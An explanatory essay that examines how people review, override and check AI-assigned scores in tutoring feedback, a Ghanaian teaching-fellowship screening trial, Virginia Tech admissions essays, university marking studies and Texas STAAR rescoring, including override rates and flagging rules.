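The essays had rubrics of about 35 items, such as identifying almond milk and oat milk as substitutes in consumption. For each item, OpenAI's GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, rated the item as met or missing, and drafted a comment. An assistant could reverse the rating with a click. The software then accepted the new rating and changed its draft comment from praise to criticism, or vice versa.

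The trial mainly tested whether the tool helped students. When assistants used it, students' revised drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher, although the scores came from the same GPT-4o method that had originally rated the essays. A later quiz showed no difference in learning.

Assistants reported that the AI tended to be too strict, and they preferred this to leniency. One explained that if the AI wrongly passed an item, "I might skip over something." Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that such a tool should err on the strict side.

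The Greek results only partly support this advice. Gaps were larger for lenient errors than for harsh ones, which fits the assistants' worry. But harsh errors were the ones teachers corrected less when they thought an AI had made them. An overly strict rating gives the student an unnecessary comment on a first draft, but loses them marks on a final exam.

According to the log, assistants kept 21,523 of the AI's ratings and changed 2,747, an agreement rate of 88.7%. Lu and colleagues count this agreement as support for the AI's accuracy and the changes as evidence that the assistants did not accept suggestions blindly. But as with Offices A and B, the log alone can't show whether the assistants changed the ratings that were wrong.

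In a separate check by Lu and colleagues, an outside expert rated 60 of the course's essays by hand and agreed with the AI on 84.6% of 2,100 ratings. If the expert was always right and the AI was wrong equally often on the assistants' essays, then 154 of every 1,000 AI ratings were wrong. The assistants changed 113 of every 1,000. Each rating has only two possible values, so every change either corrected an error or introduced one.

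| What the 113 changes hit | Errors left per 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|
| Only wrong ratings | 41 |
| Half wrong, half right | 154 |
| Only right ratings | 267 |

All three rows have the same 88.7% agreement. In the middle one, the assistants' review achieves nothing.

The assistants were probably much closer to the top row than the bottom. They had done very well in the course, had a semester of training in giving feedback, and met weekly to agree on standards. They also spent about as long on each essay with the tool as without it, and said they formed their own view before checking the AI's.

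But they reported this last point themselves, and the log can't confirm it. The AI's rating was already filled in when an assistant opened the essay, so keeping it took no action. Assistants who used the tool also gave scores more consistent with each other's, which might mean that it helped them follow the rubric or that the same suggestions influenced all of them.

Assistants reversed an average of 4.74 ratings per first draft on the semester's first assignment but only 0.67 on the second. A manager who saw this drop might suspect that reviewers had stopped paying attention. (The paper's averages per essay imply about 2,000 changes in total rather than 2,747, so the override rate is uncertain.)

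Lu and colleagues instead think clearer rubrics made the AI more accurate. Growing complacency is an unlikely explanation because the assistants swapped conditions between assignments, so different people used the tool the second time. Within each assignment, the number of changes was also nearly the same for first and final drafts. Still, the second group may have been less inclined to disagree with the AI.

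An answer key would help to separate these explanations. Lu and colleagues could have created one by planting ratings they knew to be wrong, but they may not have needed to. The expert's 60 essays came from a random sample and probably include some that assistants had reviewed with the tool. Comparing the AI's, the assistant's and the expert's ratings of those essays, item by item, would show how many of the assistants' changes corrected errors and how many errors they missed.

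## A Ghanaian fellowship that showed reviewers the AI's grade second

The Greek teachers saw a first mark before giving their own. In a field experiment in Ghana, reviewers graded first and then saw the AI's grade, and they mostly stuck to their own. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott report the experiment in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (2025). They worked with a nonprofit that places recent graduates as teachers in deprived rural schools for two years. The trial's public registration, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023), names the nonprofit as Lead for Ghana and dates the trial to July and August 2023.

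Applicants answer six essay questions, such as what an excellent education is and when they overcame a challenge. Reviewers, who are staff or former fellows, grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a detailed rubric. The fellowship invites applicants with a total of 18 or more to an assessment day, which includes an interview, a group activity, a problem-solving exercise and a mock lesson. Anyone who averages at least 50 out of 100 that day gets an offer. The assessors are different people from the essay reviewers and did not know how each applicant had reached the assessment day, so their scores are a separate check on the reviewers' choices.

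The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications, containing 4,182 answers, to three pipelines. A human reviewer and OpenAI's GPT-4 both graded every application. GPT-4 had the rubric and some extra criteria but no graded examples. The reviewer's grades decided who was invited in the human-only pipeline (194 applications) and the assisted pipeline (328), but in the assisted pipeline she saw GPT-4's grades before finalising her own. In the AI-only pipeline (175), GPT-4's grades decided who was invited.

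### Two grades for every answer

When a reviewer opened an application, the software showed her whether she would get AI help. She then read an answer beside the rubric and entered a grade. For assisted applications, a second screen showed the answer and rubric again with GPT-4's grade, and she had to enter a grade again. For half of the assisted applications, this screen also gave a rationale for why the answer deserved that grade and not the one above or below.

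This is human-first review with a mild form of contesting. The reviewer has to look again, but she can keep her grade without giving a reason or asking anyone's permission.

Her first grade wasn't completely independent of the AI, because reviewers who knew they would get its help spent about 10% less time before entering their first grade. This doesn't seem to have changed the grades much, since they matched GPT-4's for 36% of answers whether or not reviewers expected help.

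GPT-4 gave the same grade as the human reviewers for 36% of answers. Two reviewers who independently graded about 100 applications did only somewhat better, agreeing on 44% of answers. GPT-4 was also much more generous than the reviewers. It gave the higher grade for 56% of answers and the lower one for 8%, and its average grade was 3.7, compared with 3.0 for the humans.

### Reviewers gave way more often to harsh grades

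Reviewers overrode GPT-4 in 80.6% of cases where their first grade differed from GPT-4's. The rate depended heavily on whether GPT-4's grade was higher or lower than theirs.

| | GPT-4 more generous | GPT-4 harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changed her first grade | 23% | 62% |
| Final grade still differed from GPT-4's (override) | 86.8% | 44.9% |

Reviewers changed their first grade in 28.5% of all disagreements but matched GPT-4 in only 19.4%. In most of the remaining 9%, they presumably moved partway toward GPT-4's grade, so it had some influence even on these overrides.

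Reviewers accepted GPT-4's harsh grades more readily, which resembles what happened with the Greek teachers but may have a simpler explanation here. GPT-4 was so lenient that when it gave a lower grade than the reviewer, her grade was probably unusually high. A reviewer who noticed this would be right to take its low grades more seriously than its high ones.

Reviewers spent about three minutes on each answer without assistance and 13–17% longer with it. Most of the extra time went on answers where the two grades differed. Reviewers therefore seem to have done some rereading, and the 80.6% probably didn't come from people just clicking through the second screen.

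### Essays that ChatGPT wrote

A detection program classed 45% of the applicants' answers as AI-written, and 60% of applicants had submitted at least one such answer. The program classed none of the previous year's essays, which predated ChatGPT, as AI-written. The rubric did not tell reviewers to penalise AI use. GPT-4 graded AI-written answers nearly half a point higher than other answers, while humans graded them only about 0.3 points higher.

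In the assisted pipeline, reviewers overrode GPT-4 on about 50% of the answers that applicants seemed to have written themselves and about 58% of the AI-written ones. Awuah and colleagues think reviewers gradually learned to recognise AI-written text, saw that GPT-4 didn't mark it down, and lost trust in the tool.

The timing supports only part of this. Among answers where the first grades differed, the override rate was about 12 percentage points higher in the last third of a reviewer's pile than in the first third. But it rose about as much for human-written answers as for AI-written ones. Reviewers seem to have trusted GPT-4 less as they went on, though perhaps not because of ChatGPT.

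The rationale made reviewers follow GPT-4 more often, but only on human-written answers. Awuah and colleagues speculate that the rationale showed GPT-4 hadn't considered who wrote the essay, so reviewers who suspected the applicant had used ChatGPT disregarded it. If so, a system that contests an override needs to respond to the reviewer's actual objection. Explaining how well an essay meets the rubric doesn't address a reviewer's suspicion that the applicant didn't write it.

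### Letting GPT-4 decide produced more offers

| Share of applications | Human-only | Assisted | AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the assessment day | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
| Attended | 28.4% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Accepted it | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |

After adjusting for differences between applications and reviewers, Awuah and colleagues estimate that AI-only selection raised offers by 17.4 percentage points and hires by 10.9, compared with human-only selection. The estimated gains from AI assistance were 4.9 points for offers and 1.9 for hires, neither statistically significant. The estimate for offers is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 12, so it doesn't show that assistance was useless.

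Reviewers also knew that some of their unaided grades would not count, because half of the applications they graded without help later went to the AI-only pipeline. This may have made them less careful, in which case the human-only results understate how well they could grade on their own.

VoxDev's *How should development economists think about the future of AI?* (2025), based on an interview with Yanagizawa-Drott, presents the result as a challenge to the belief that a human in the loop necessarily improves decisions. It also wrongly describes the assisted reviewers as seeing the AI's recommendation first.

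### Were the overrides mistakes?

The AI-only pipeline screened out few applicants. It invited 93% of them, whereas the nonprofit invites about half in a typical year. The cut-off of 18 was designed for human graders, and GPT-4's lenient grading in effect lowered it. Inviting more people to the assessment day will naturally lead to more offers, and the nonprofit could have done that without AI by accepting lower scores. The table therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4's advice was good and the reviewers were wrong to reject it, although Awuah and colleagues lean towards this view and link the overrides to algorithm aversion.

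This objection only partly excuses the reviewers. For every 100 applicants, the AI-only pipeline led to about 26 more invitations and 14 more offers than the assisted one. The researchers assigned applicants to the pipelines at random, so the two groups should have been equally good on average. Because GPT-4 let nearly everybody through, the extra 26 were mostly the kind of people assisted reviewers turned away. On these figures, about half of them earned offers, compared with 38% of those the assisted reviewers invited.

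That estimate is very rough, and the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths. Still, there is no sign that the people the reviewers rejected did clearly worse than the people they invited, as they should have if the reviewers had been good at keeping out weak candidates.

The individual grades may still have been right. Suppose a reviewer gives an answer a 3, sees GPT-4's 4 and keeps the 3. She may be right by the rubric. Enough of her 3s could leave the applicant on 17, below the cut-off. If the applicant would have done well at the assessment day, the rejection was a mistake, but the cut-off may be at fault rather than her grading.

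A fairer comparison looks at the same number of top-ranked applicants from each pipeline, so that GPT-4 gets no credit for inviting more people.

| Applicants compared | Offer rate, human-only | Difference, assisted | Difference, AI-only | p-value, AI-only against assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 31.9% | +8.2 points | +17.4 points | 0.26 |
| Top 30 | 31.2% | +11.4 points | +25.4 points | 0.19 |
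| Top 10 | 33.3% | +28.1 points | +37.5 points | 0.50 |

AI-only selection did significantly better than human-only selection at all three sizes, so generosity alone doesn't explain GPT-4's success. But no comparison found a significant difference between AI-only selection and the assisted pipeline, where the overrides happened, so the comparisons can't show that the overrides made the ranking worse.

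The comparisons have other weaknesses. Even with tied applicants included, the top-10 row covers only 63 people across all three pipelines. The assisted pipeline had nearly twice as many applications as either of the others, so its top 50 were a more select group, which probably makes its results look better. The researchers had registered a similar comparison without fixing the number of applicants, but they planned to use scores from the assessment day. The published version uses offers instead, so a good candidate who couldn't attend counts as a failure, and half of all invited applicants did not attend.

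Awuah and colleagues also checked how well essay grades predicted results on the assessment day. The correlation was 0.35 in the AI-only pipeline, 0.16 in the assisted one and 0.07 in the human-only one. The comparison is unfair to the humans because GPT-4 sent nearly everyone to the assessment, while the human-only pipeline sent only people with high human grades. Correlations tend to shrink when the low end of the scale is missing.

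A better test put both grades into one model for the 247 people who attended. GPT-4's grade had the larger coefficient, but the difference between the coefficients was not significant. In the version with more controls, the human grade also helped to predict the result after controlling for GPT-4's grade. The reviewers seem to have noticed something that GPT-4 missed, so combining the two grades might predict the result better than either one alone. The assisted pipeline didn't test this, because the reviewer chose the final grade instead of the two grades being averaged.

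The evidence against the reviewers is strongest for AI-written applications. In the AI-only pipeline, about 43% of applicants whose whole application was AI-written received offers, compared with about 37% of the rest. In the assisted pipeline, the figures were about 16% and 29%. By the nonprofit's own test, applicants who relied on ChatGPT were no worse than the others, and reviewers who held it against them probably turned away good teachers. But only about 60 of the AI-only applications were entirely AI-written. The assessment day also may not have measured what reviewers disliked about these applicants, such as a lack of honesty or effort, and the experiment did not measure anyone's later teaching in the classroom.

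The reviewers had some reason to be wary of these essays. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in hiring and startup investing and estimate that giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators' screening 4–9% less accurate, though it made screening more accurate for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. But if an essay reveals less about its author, it makes sense to give it less weight in the decision rather than a lower grade, which would treat a lack of information as evidence against the applicant.

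### Would reviewers have followed an AI grade they saw first?

The Ghana experiment can't answer this, because no reviewer saw GPT-4's grade before entering her own. The nearest comparison is in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which studies a health innovation competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In 2024, 228 people screened 48 entries, marking each as pass or fail. Some could see GPT-4's recommendation while they worked.

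Screeners without help agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw its recommendation, and to 75% when they also saw a rationale. Showing the recommendation removed about 40% of the disagreement, compared with about 18% in Ghana. This difference fits the idea that an AI's judgement has more influence when people see it early. However, the MIT Solve screeners chose between only two options and had a countdown timer of two and a half minutes, which may also have encouraged them to agree.

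Experiments that vary only when people see the AI's judgement are more informative. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people in Spain judge from witness testimony whether defendants were guilty, with an AI assessment that was sometimes wrong. A wrong assessment reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement. Yan's trainee teachers also resisted bad advice better when they judged first. When the advice was right, judging first lowered their estimated odds of a correct answer by 18%, but the interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher, so it is unclear whether judging first made them less accurate in those cases.

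Human-first review makes most sense where an institution worries more about the AI's mistakes than about the reviewer's. If GPT-4 really was the better judge of Ghanaian applicants, showing its grade second may have made reviewers less likely to follow advice they should have taken.

Adding a rationale probably won't fix this. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the MIT Solve experiment, reports that rationales made screeners follow GPT-4 more without improving their decisions. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) quotes a newer version of the research, which concludes that rationales suppress "productive" (corrective) overrides. In that version, the researchers judged decisions against the verdict of an independent expert panel.

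Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often without making those overrides more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI guessed from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a guess if the explanation highlighted words related to gender rather than to the job, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

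### Newer experiments gave the AI a different job

The version of GPT-4 used in Ghana dates from March 2023 and is now old. Awuah and colleagues had three models from 2024 grade the same essays. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average grades of about 3.5, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 3.1, close to the human average of 3.0. With the same cut-off of 18, Gemini would probably have invited far fewer people than GPT-4 did. Today's models are much more capable, but an institution cannot infer from that alone how many applicants they would let through.

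The newer selection experiments have mostly used AI to collect information rather than to grade the same essay again. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied a recruitment platform where an AI interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and reports on their skills. All 1,108 candidates in their first experiment took the interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports when making their shortlists. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the finalists. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

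The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so it is barely statistically significant. A second experiment, in a live hiring process, found a similar gain that was not significant, and about three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Two of the researchers also work for the company that runs the platform.

*Better Together* and the Ghana study don't really conflict. A Ghanaian reviewer who gave an applicant a 3 and then saw GPT-4's grade of 4 learned that another reader disagreed, but nothing new about the applicant. A recruiter who reads that a candidate couldn't answer basic questions about a programming language listed on his CV has a much better reason to change her mind.

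*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, describes a larger trial by Jabarian and Henkel that randomised 67,056 job applications. Applicants interviewed by an AI received more offers than those interviewed by a person, and more of them started work and stayed through the early period of the job. In both groups, human recruiters evaluated the applicants and made the hiring decisions. Unlike the Ghanaian trial, this one followed people into the job, but its recruiters did not have to decide whether to keep their own grade after seeing the AI's.

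Aka and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hoffman and others of managers who could overrule the score from a job test. Managers who did so hired people who left sooner than hires based on the score would have. As in Ghana, the human and the algorithm disagreed about whom to select, but Hoffman and others measured how long people stayed in the job, not whether they passed another round of selection.

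## University essay readers that call in a second human

The Ghanaian reviewers settled each disagreement with GPT-4 themselves. At Virginia Tech, a public university in the US, an AI model and a human reader both score each application essay, and the university routinely brings in a second human if the scores are far enough apart.

### One human, one model and a two-point gap

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays, each scored on a 12-point scale. Until 2025, two people read each essay, and a third joined if their scores differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that from the 2025–26 cycle, one human and one AI model would score each essay, and a second human would join if the scores differed by more than two points.

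Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the model's role as confirming the human reader's score, and people still make every admissions decision. If the reader gives a 9 and the model a 7, the reader's score apparently stands and nothing more happens.

The university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rubric. Louis Hickman, a psychologist there, leads the research team. He also co-wrote *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), in which people rated 3,131 application essays for seven qualities, such as leadership. Language models trained on those ratings could reproduce them across demographic groups.

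Virginia Tech made the change because of the volume of applications, which reached 57,622 for about 7,000 places in the previous cycle. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment, said the model would save at least 8,000 hours (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). At his figure of two minutes per essay, reading all four essays from every applicant once takes about 7,700 hours. His estimate is therefore close to the time saved by removing one human reading of every essay, and it does not appear to subtract time for the second readings that the model triggers.

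Neither the announcement nor the FAQs state how often a second human reads an essay, and Gecker doesn't report it either. The university says it tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but neither document includes the results. They also don't state whether the second human sees the earlier scores. A reader who knows that the first two scores were 9 and 5 may be drawn to a 7.

### Machine scores as a check on human raters

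Testing companies used automated essay scoring long before language models. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to a 1966 program that predicted human scores from features such as word count and punctuation. Testing organisations later built more elaborate programs, including e-rater and IntelliMetric, and trained them on essays that people had scored.

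*AI Will Soon Be Reading & Evaluating Some College Admissions Essays*, a blog post by the test-preparation company Applerouth, reports that the GMAT business school exam replaced one of its two human graders with a machine. The human and machine scores differed by more than one point in under 5% of cases. ETS later used its e-rater software on the GRE to produce a "check score", which didn't count towards the result but could send the essay to a second human grader.

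A check score is suited to catching lapses in attention or consistency. Human readers get tired, skip a paragraph or drift from the rubric late in the day. The program doesn't have these problems (Espinoza says the AI "doesn't get grumpy"), so when a reader slips in one of these ways, the two scores will often differ noticeably.

But the check is only as reliable as the machine's scores. Li and colleagues write that older programs agreed well with humans on the kinds of writing they were trained on but often did poorly on other kinds. Their review of 65 studies found that newer language models' agreement with humans ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Only seven of the studies used essays meant to test knowledge of a subject.

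### How many essays reach the threshold

Suppose the differences between human and AI scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. That figure is only an illustration. If scores are whole numbers, a gap of more than two means three or more, which on a continuous curve begins at 2.5:

P(gap of 3 or more) ≈ P(|Z| > 2.5 / 1.7) = P(|Z| > 1.47) ≈ 14%

Z is a standard normal variable. At last year's volume, 14% of essays would be about 32,000 essays and 1,100 hours of extra reading, so most of Espinoza's saving would remain. Each applicant writes four essays, so about 45% of applicants would have at least one essay read again if the gaps were independent, and fewer would if the gaps clustered on particular applicants.

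The rate changes quickly with the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of the differences | Essays sent to a second human |
|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 5% |
| 1.7 points | 14% |
| 2.0 points | 21% |
| 2.5 points | 32% |

The rate of calls to a second human also depends on whether the model is lenient or harsh overall. If the model scored one point higher than the humans on average, with the same standard deviation of 1.7, the rate would rise from 14% to 21%. The human would have given the lower score in about nine-tenths of the flagged cases, so a model as generous as GPT-4 was in Ghana would mostly trigger checks on strict readers.

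Virginia Tech says it cut the threshold from four points to two to ensure accuracy. The new rule probably flags more essays, although the two thresholds aren't directly comparable because two people usually differ from each other more than one person differs from a well-trained model. If human and AI errors are independent and the differences between human and AI scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, the differences between two humans' scores have a standard deviation of at most 1.7 × √2, or 2.4. The old rule would then have called in a third reader for at most 6% of essays.

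On the other hand, every essay used to get at least two human readings. In this example, 86% now get one.

### Errors that both readers share

A gap rule has a blind spot that no choice of threshold can remove. Write the human's score as the fair score plus an error, and do the same for the AI's:

gap = (fair score + human error) − (fair score + AI error) = human error − AI error

Subtracting the model's score from the human's cancels out the fair score and any error the two share. If an unusual essay deserves a 10, but the human gives it a 6 and the model gives it a 5, the one-point gap is too small to bring in a second human, and the 6 goes into the file.

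The flag rate doesn't show how often this happens. Both columns in the table below have a flag rate of 14%, but human and AI errors are unrelated in the first column and have a correlation of 0.5 in the second.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each reader's errors | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Essays flagged | 14% | 14% |
| Essays where the human is off by more than 2.5 points | 4% | 14% |
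| Share of those that the rule flags | 63% | 28% |

An admissions office whose readers make correlated errors would have nearly four times as many badly scored essays as one whose readers make uncorrelated errors, and it would catch a much smaller share of them, but the two offices' logs would look the same.

Virginia Tech's model probably shares some of the human readers' scoring habits because it was trained on the university's own past essays. If readers there had always marked down essays written as a list of pharmacy receipts, the model would probably do so too. The system would then flag a reader who gave such an essay a high score, but not one who marked it down.

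### AI marks pulled towards the middle

OpRaise, a research project led from Cambridge, compared AI marks with human ones on real university essays. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Academics had already marked each one out of 100 in the normal way. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best prompt for each model and tested it on the rest.

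Students and staff cared most about one measure, the degree band, which is a First for 70 and above, an upper second for 60–69, and so on down. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* puts agreement on the band at 35–65%. For the three models combined, it was 63% at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

All three models pulled their marks towards about 61. Where human marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the AI marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. Telling the models to resist this tendency didn't make any of them more accurate, and it made Claude slightly worse.

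*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's May 2026 press release, suggests that accuracy varied between universities because some had a wider range of marks. The full paper, published in October, mostly contradicts this. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of marks explained only 12% of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The models were less accurate on Manchester Metropolitan's assignments, even among assignments in the same band. A university that copies another's threshold could therefore have a very different rate of second reads.

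### Why the best and worst marks get flagged

OpRaise opposes letting AI decide marks but supports using it to check human marking. The AI would mark each essay independently of the human marker, and a large difference would trigger another human review. Virginia Tech does something similar. The proposal is in tension with the report's conclusion that agreement on bands was too low for any use of AI marking. It can only work if large gaps between the two marks are informative even when the AI's marks are poor.

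The compression makes that doubtful. The middle column below shows how far the AI marks were from the human ones on average. The last column is illustrative and assumes that a university reviews every gap of more than ten marks and that AI marks scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 5.

| Human mark | Average AI mark minus human mark | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 | 63% |
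| 50–59 | +2.9 | 8% |
| 60–64 | −1.7 | 6% |
| 65–69 | −3.9 | 11% |
| 70 and above | −11.9 | 65% |

A marker who awarded a First would face review about ten times as often as one who awarded a 62, even if both had marked equally well. Markers who noticed this might start giving 68s to avoid review.

The check would also miss excellent essays that a human marked too low. If a tired marker gave a 62 to work that deserved a 75, the AI would probably give it a mark in the mid-60s, so no second human would read the essay.

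Some extra attention to extreme marks is reasonable. The essays with the highest marks include some that the marker overrated, so even a very good second marker would score that group lower on average. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers on comparable work. If two such markers spread their marks equally widely, a ten-point difference in the first marker's marks would shrink to between 4.7 and 9.3 points in the second's. The AI models shrank it to 3 points at most, so most of the flags on Firsts would probably come from the models compressing the marks rather than human mistakes.

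Simple repairs don't help much. To match the spread of human marks, the researchers had to stretch the combined AI marks by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university. This also stretched the random errors, and the average error was more than a mark higher than when they corrected only for the AI's overall harshness. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either, because the three models all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent.

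Virginia Tech's model may show less compression because the university trained it on local essays, whereas the OpRaise models were given no marked examples. The university could settle this by publishing its flag rate for each human score.

### Exams where AI marks matched the graders

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for AI marking. Two humans graded every submission to a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best AI setup, using Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two graders by 1.64 marks out of 35, while the graders differed from each other by 2.61 marks.

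That comparison favours the AI, because averaging two graders cancels some of their errors. The researchers therefore also ran a fairer test, which treats the AI as a third grader. For each student, G₁ and G₂ are the human marks:

d = ½(|AI − G₁| + |AI − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

A negative d means that the AI disagreed with the humans less than they disagreed with each other. This was true of Gemini 3 Flash on average, with a mean d of −0.54.

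The team also trained five small models on the human grades. The models' errors tended to be largest for students on whom the two graders disagreed. A flagging system needs this pattern, because a large gap between the model's grade and the human's would then often indicate an answer that is hard to mark and worth another opinion.

But these were programming questions, each with a reference solution. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared different kinds of physics work. AI and human markers ranked answers to structured questions in a fairly similar order, with a correlation above 0.6, and for scientific plots the correlation was above 0.83. For 55 scripts of five short essays each, it was close to zero. Showing the models example essays with their marks brought the average AI mark closer to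 the human average but didn't improve the ranking.

If the ranking is that poor, the AI's mark is little more than a number from the middle of the scale. The gap between the two marks then mainly measures how far the human's mark is from the middle, so a flag gives almost no information about the essay.

The programming study also shows how easily a change of prompt can shift a flag rate. Habibullah and colleagues added a short instruction to grade harshly, including a ban on partial credit for code that didn't run. The instruction moved the marks from 14 of 17 openly available models far from the human marks, and three of those models gave almost everybody zero. The leading commercial models' marks moved much less. An office that rewords its prompt mid-season should expect its rate of second reads to change, even if its human readers grade as they did before.

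### Small gaps at a grade boundary

AI graders don't always compress the range of scores. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the AI's totals for the handwritten exams had almost exactly the same spread as the human's. The study used only 20 papers and one human grader, and its published agreement figures were calculated after a review corrected eleven of the human's grades and seven of the AI's. Those corrections suggest that a second look can catch human mistakes as well as the AI's.

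The study argues that the AI isn't ready to replace an instructor's judgement in boundary cases. A rule based only on the size of the gap between two marks handles these cases badly, because 69 and 71 fall in different degree bands while 61 and 68 fall in the same one.

A university could instead flag every essay that the human and the AI put in different bands. With OpRaise's combined marks, 37% of the Cambridge assignments and 65% of the Manchester Metropolitan ones would need a second reading, which would use up much of the time saved. For comparison, *Reliability of Claude Code* cites a system for marking engineering quizzes that would send an estimated 17% of cases to a person. It also cites a calculus exam on which the AI's marks agreed closely with teaching assistants' marks only when strict confidence limits left about 70% of the items to humans.

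A rule requiring fewer second reads would flag only disagreements that change an important outcome, such as whether a student passes, provided that avoiding a wrong decision there is worth the effort of a second read. This rule is harder to apply at Virginia Tech, where the essay score is one part of a wider decision and the university's announcement mentions no cut-off.

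## Appeals against machine-given scores

The overrides discussed so far were made by people who work for the institution that used the machine's score. Appeals come from students who received a score or schools whose rating depends on it. These people often know the work better than a reviewer does, but they dispute only the scores they dislike, so appealed scores are not representative of all scores.

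### How Texas decides which answers a person reads

Texas tests schoolchildren every year with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has given the first score to written answers in English. It learns to predict human scores from features such as grammar, spelling and meaning. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least a quarter of answers then go to trained human scorers, whose score replaces the engine's.

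The Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million reading and writing answers, of which people scored 28.2%. The agency had picked 9.6% of all answers at random to check the automated scoring engine, and another 2.3% had unusual vocabulary or an odd pattern of scores. The largest group, 16.4%, had low-confidence scores from the engine, meaning that a statistical model rated them as unusually unlikely to match a human's.

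Virginia Tech brings in a second human when a human and a model disagree. Texas can't check for disagreement on most answers because only the engine scores them, so it uses the engine's confidence estimate to decide which answers to send to people. The estimate seems to identify difficult answers, because the engine agreed with people less often on the answers they were sent. But it can't identify answers that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence, and the random check covers only about one in ten of those.

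About a tenth of essays skipped this routing. The engine gave an essay a zero without sending it to anyone if, for example, it had fewer than nine words or was mostly copied from the reading passage.

### What happened when districts asked for rescoring

In Texas, a district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. This costs $50 per student, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, by the teachers' association ATPE. The state waives the fee if the score changes, and it doesn't allow scores to go down.

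*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025) reports that districts had submitted roughly 21,600 of the previous school year's tests for rescoring. Nearly 6,200 scores, or 28%, had changed. Rescoring can't lower a score, so these should all be increases. In Dallas, scores rose on about a third of the more than 5,000 tests submitted.

Arlington submitted 4,370 requests, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, and the Dallas Express put the cost at more than $200,000. The results did not arrive until December 2025, when 38 of the district's campuses received higher scores, which moved some schools from an F to a D, the Austin Chronicle reports.

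### Why 28% is not the error rate

Critics of the engine can cite the 28%, while the state emphasises that few tests gained points. On these figures, about 0.2% of more than 3 million reading tests did. Neither number is the engine's error rate. Using the 0.2% that way assumes that every test nobody rescored was scored correctly. The 28% comes from tests that districts chose, and the fee gave them a reason to choose ones whose scores looked too low.

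Rescoring that can only raise scores would raise many of them even if the essays were chosen at random. In the random sample from spring 2024, the engine and the human scorers gave different marks for ideas, on a scale of 0 to 6, on about 46% of essays. Neither was generally harsher. Across the eight essay questions, the engine's scores averaged 0.05 points out of 10 higher than the humans'. So if people had rescored randomly chosen essays, perhaps 23% would have gained marks for ideas, and a similar share would have lost marks if the rule allowed it.

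The 28% is therefore fairly close to what ordinary disagreement between two equally strict markers would produce. The comparison is rough because the rescored tests came from a later year and also included short answers, and the random sample left out the automatic zeros.

That sample is still a much better source for an error rate, if human scores are the standard. The engine matched the human score on 87% of short answers, and two humans matched each other on 85%. Some of these answers had helped to retrain the engine, which inflates its figure a little. Averages like these could also hide a kind of writing that the engine scores unfairly. A former STAAR grader told the Austin Chronicle that students who write in a flowery way will get lower scores than they deserve, and neither the averages nor the appeals can show whether that is true.

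### The dispute in 2026

The argument has become more serious because the state can take over districts whose schools keep failing. Between October 2025 and spring 2026, it took over four because of low STAAR results. A group of districts had already sued, arguing that automated scoring compromised the test's validity. The state replies that it pauses scoring and reprograms the engine whenever the engine's scores don't match human scores closely enough.

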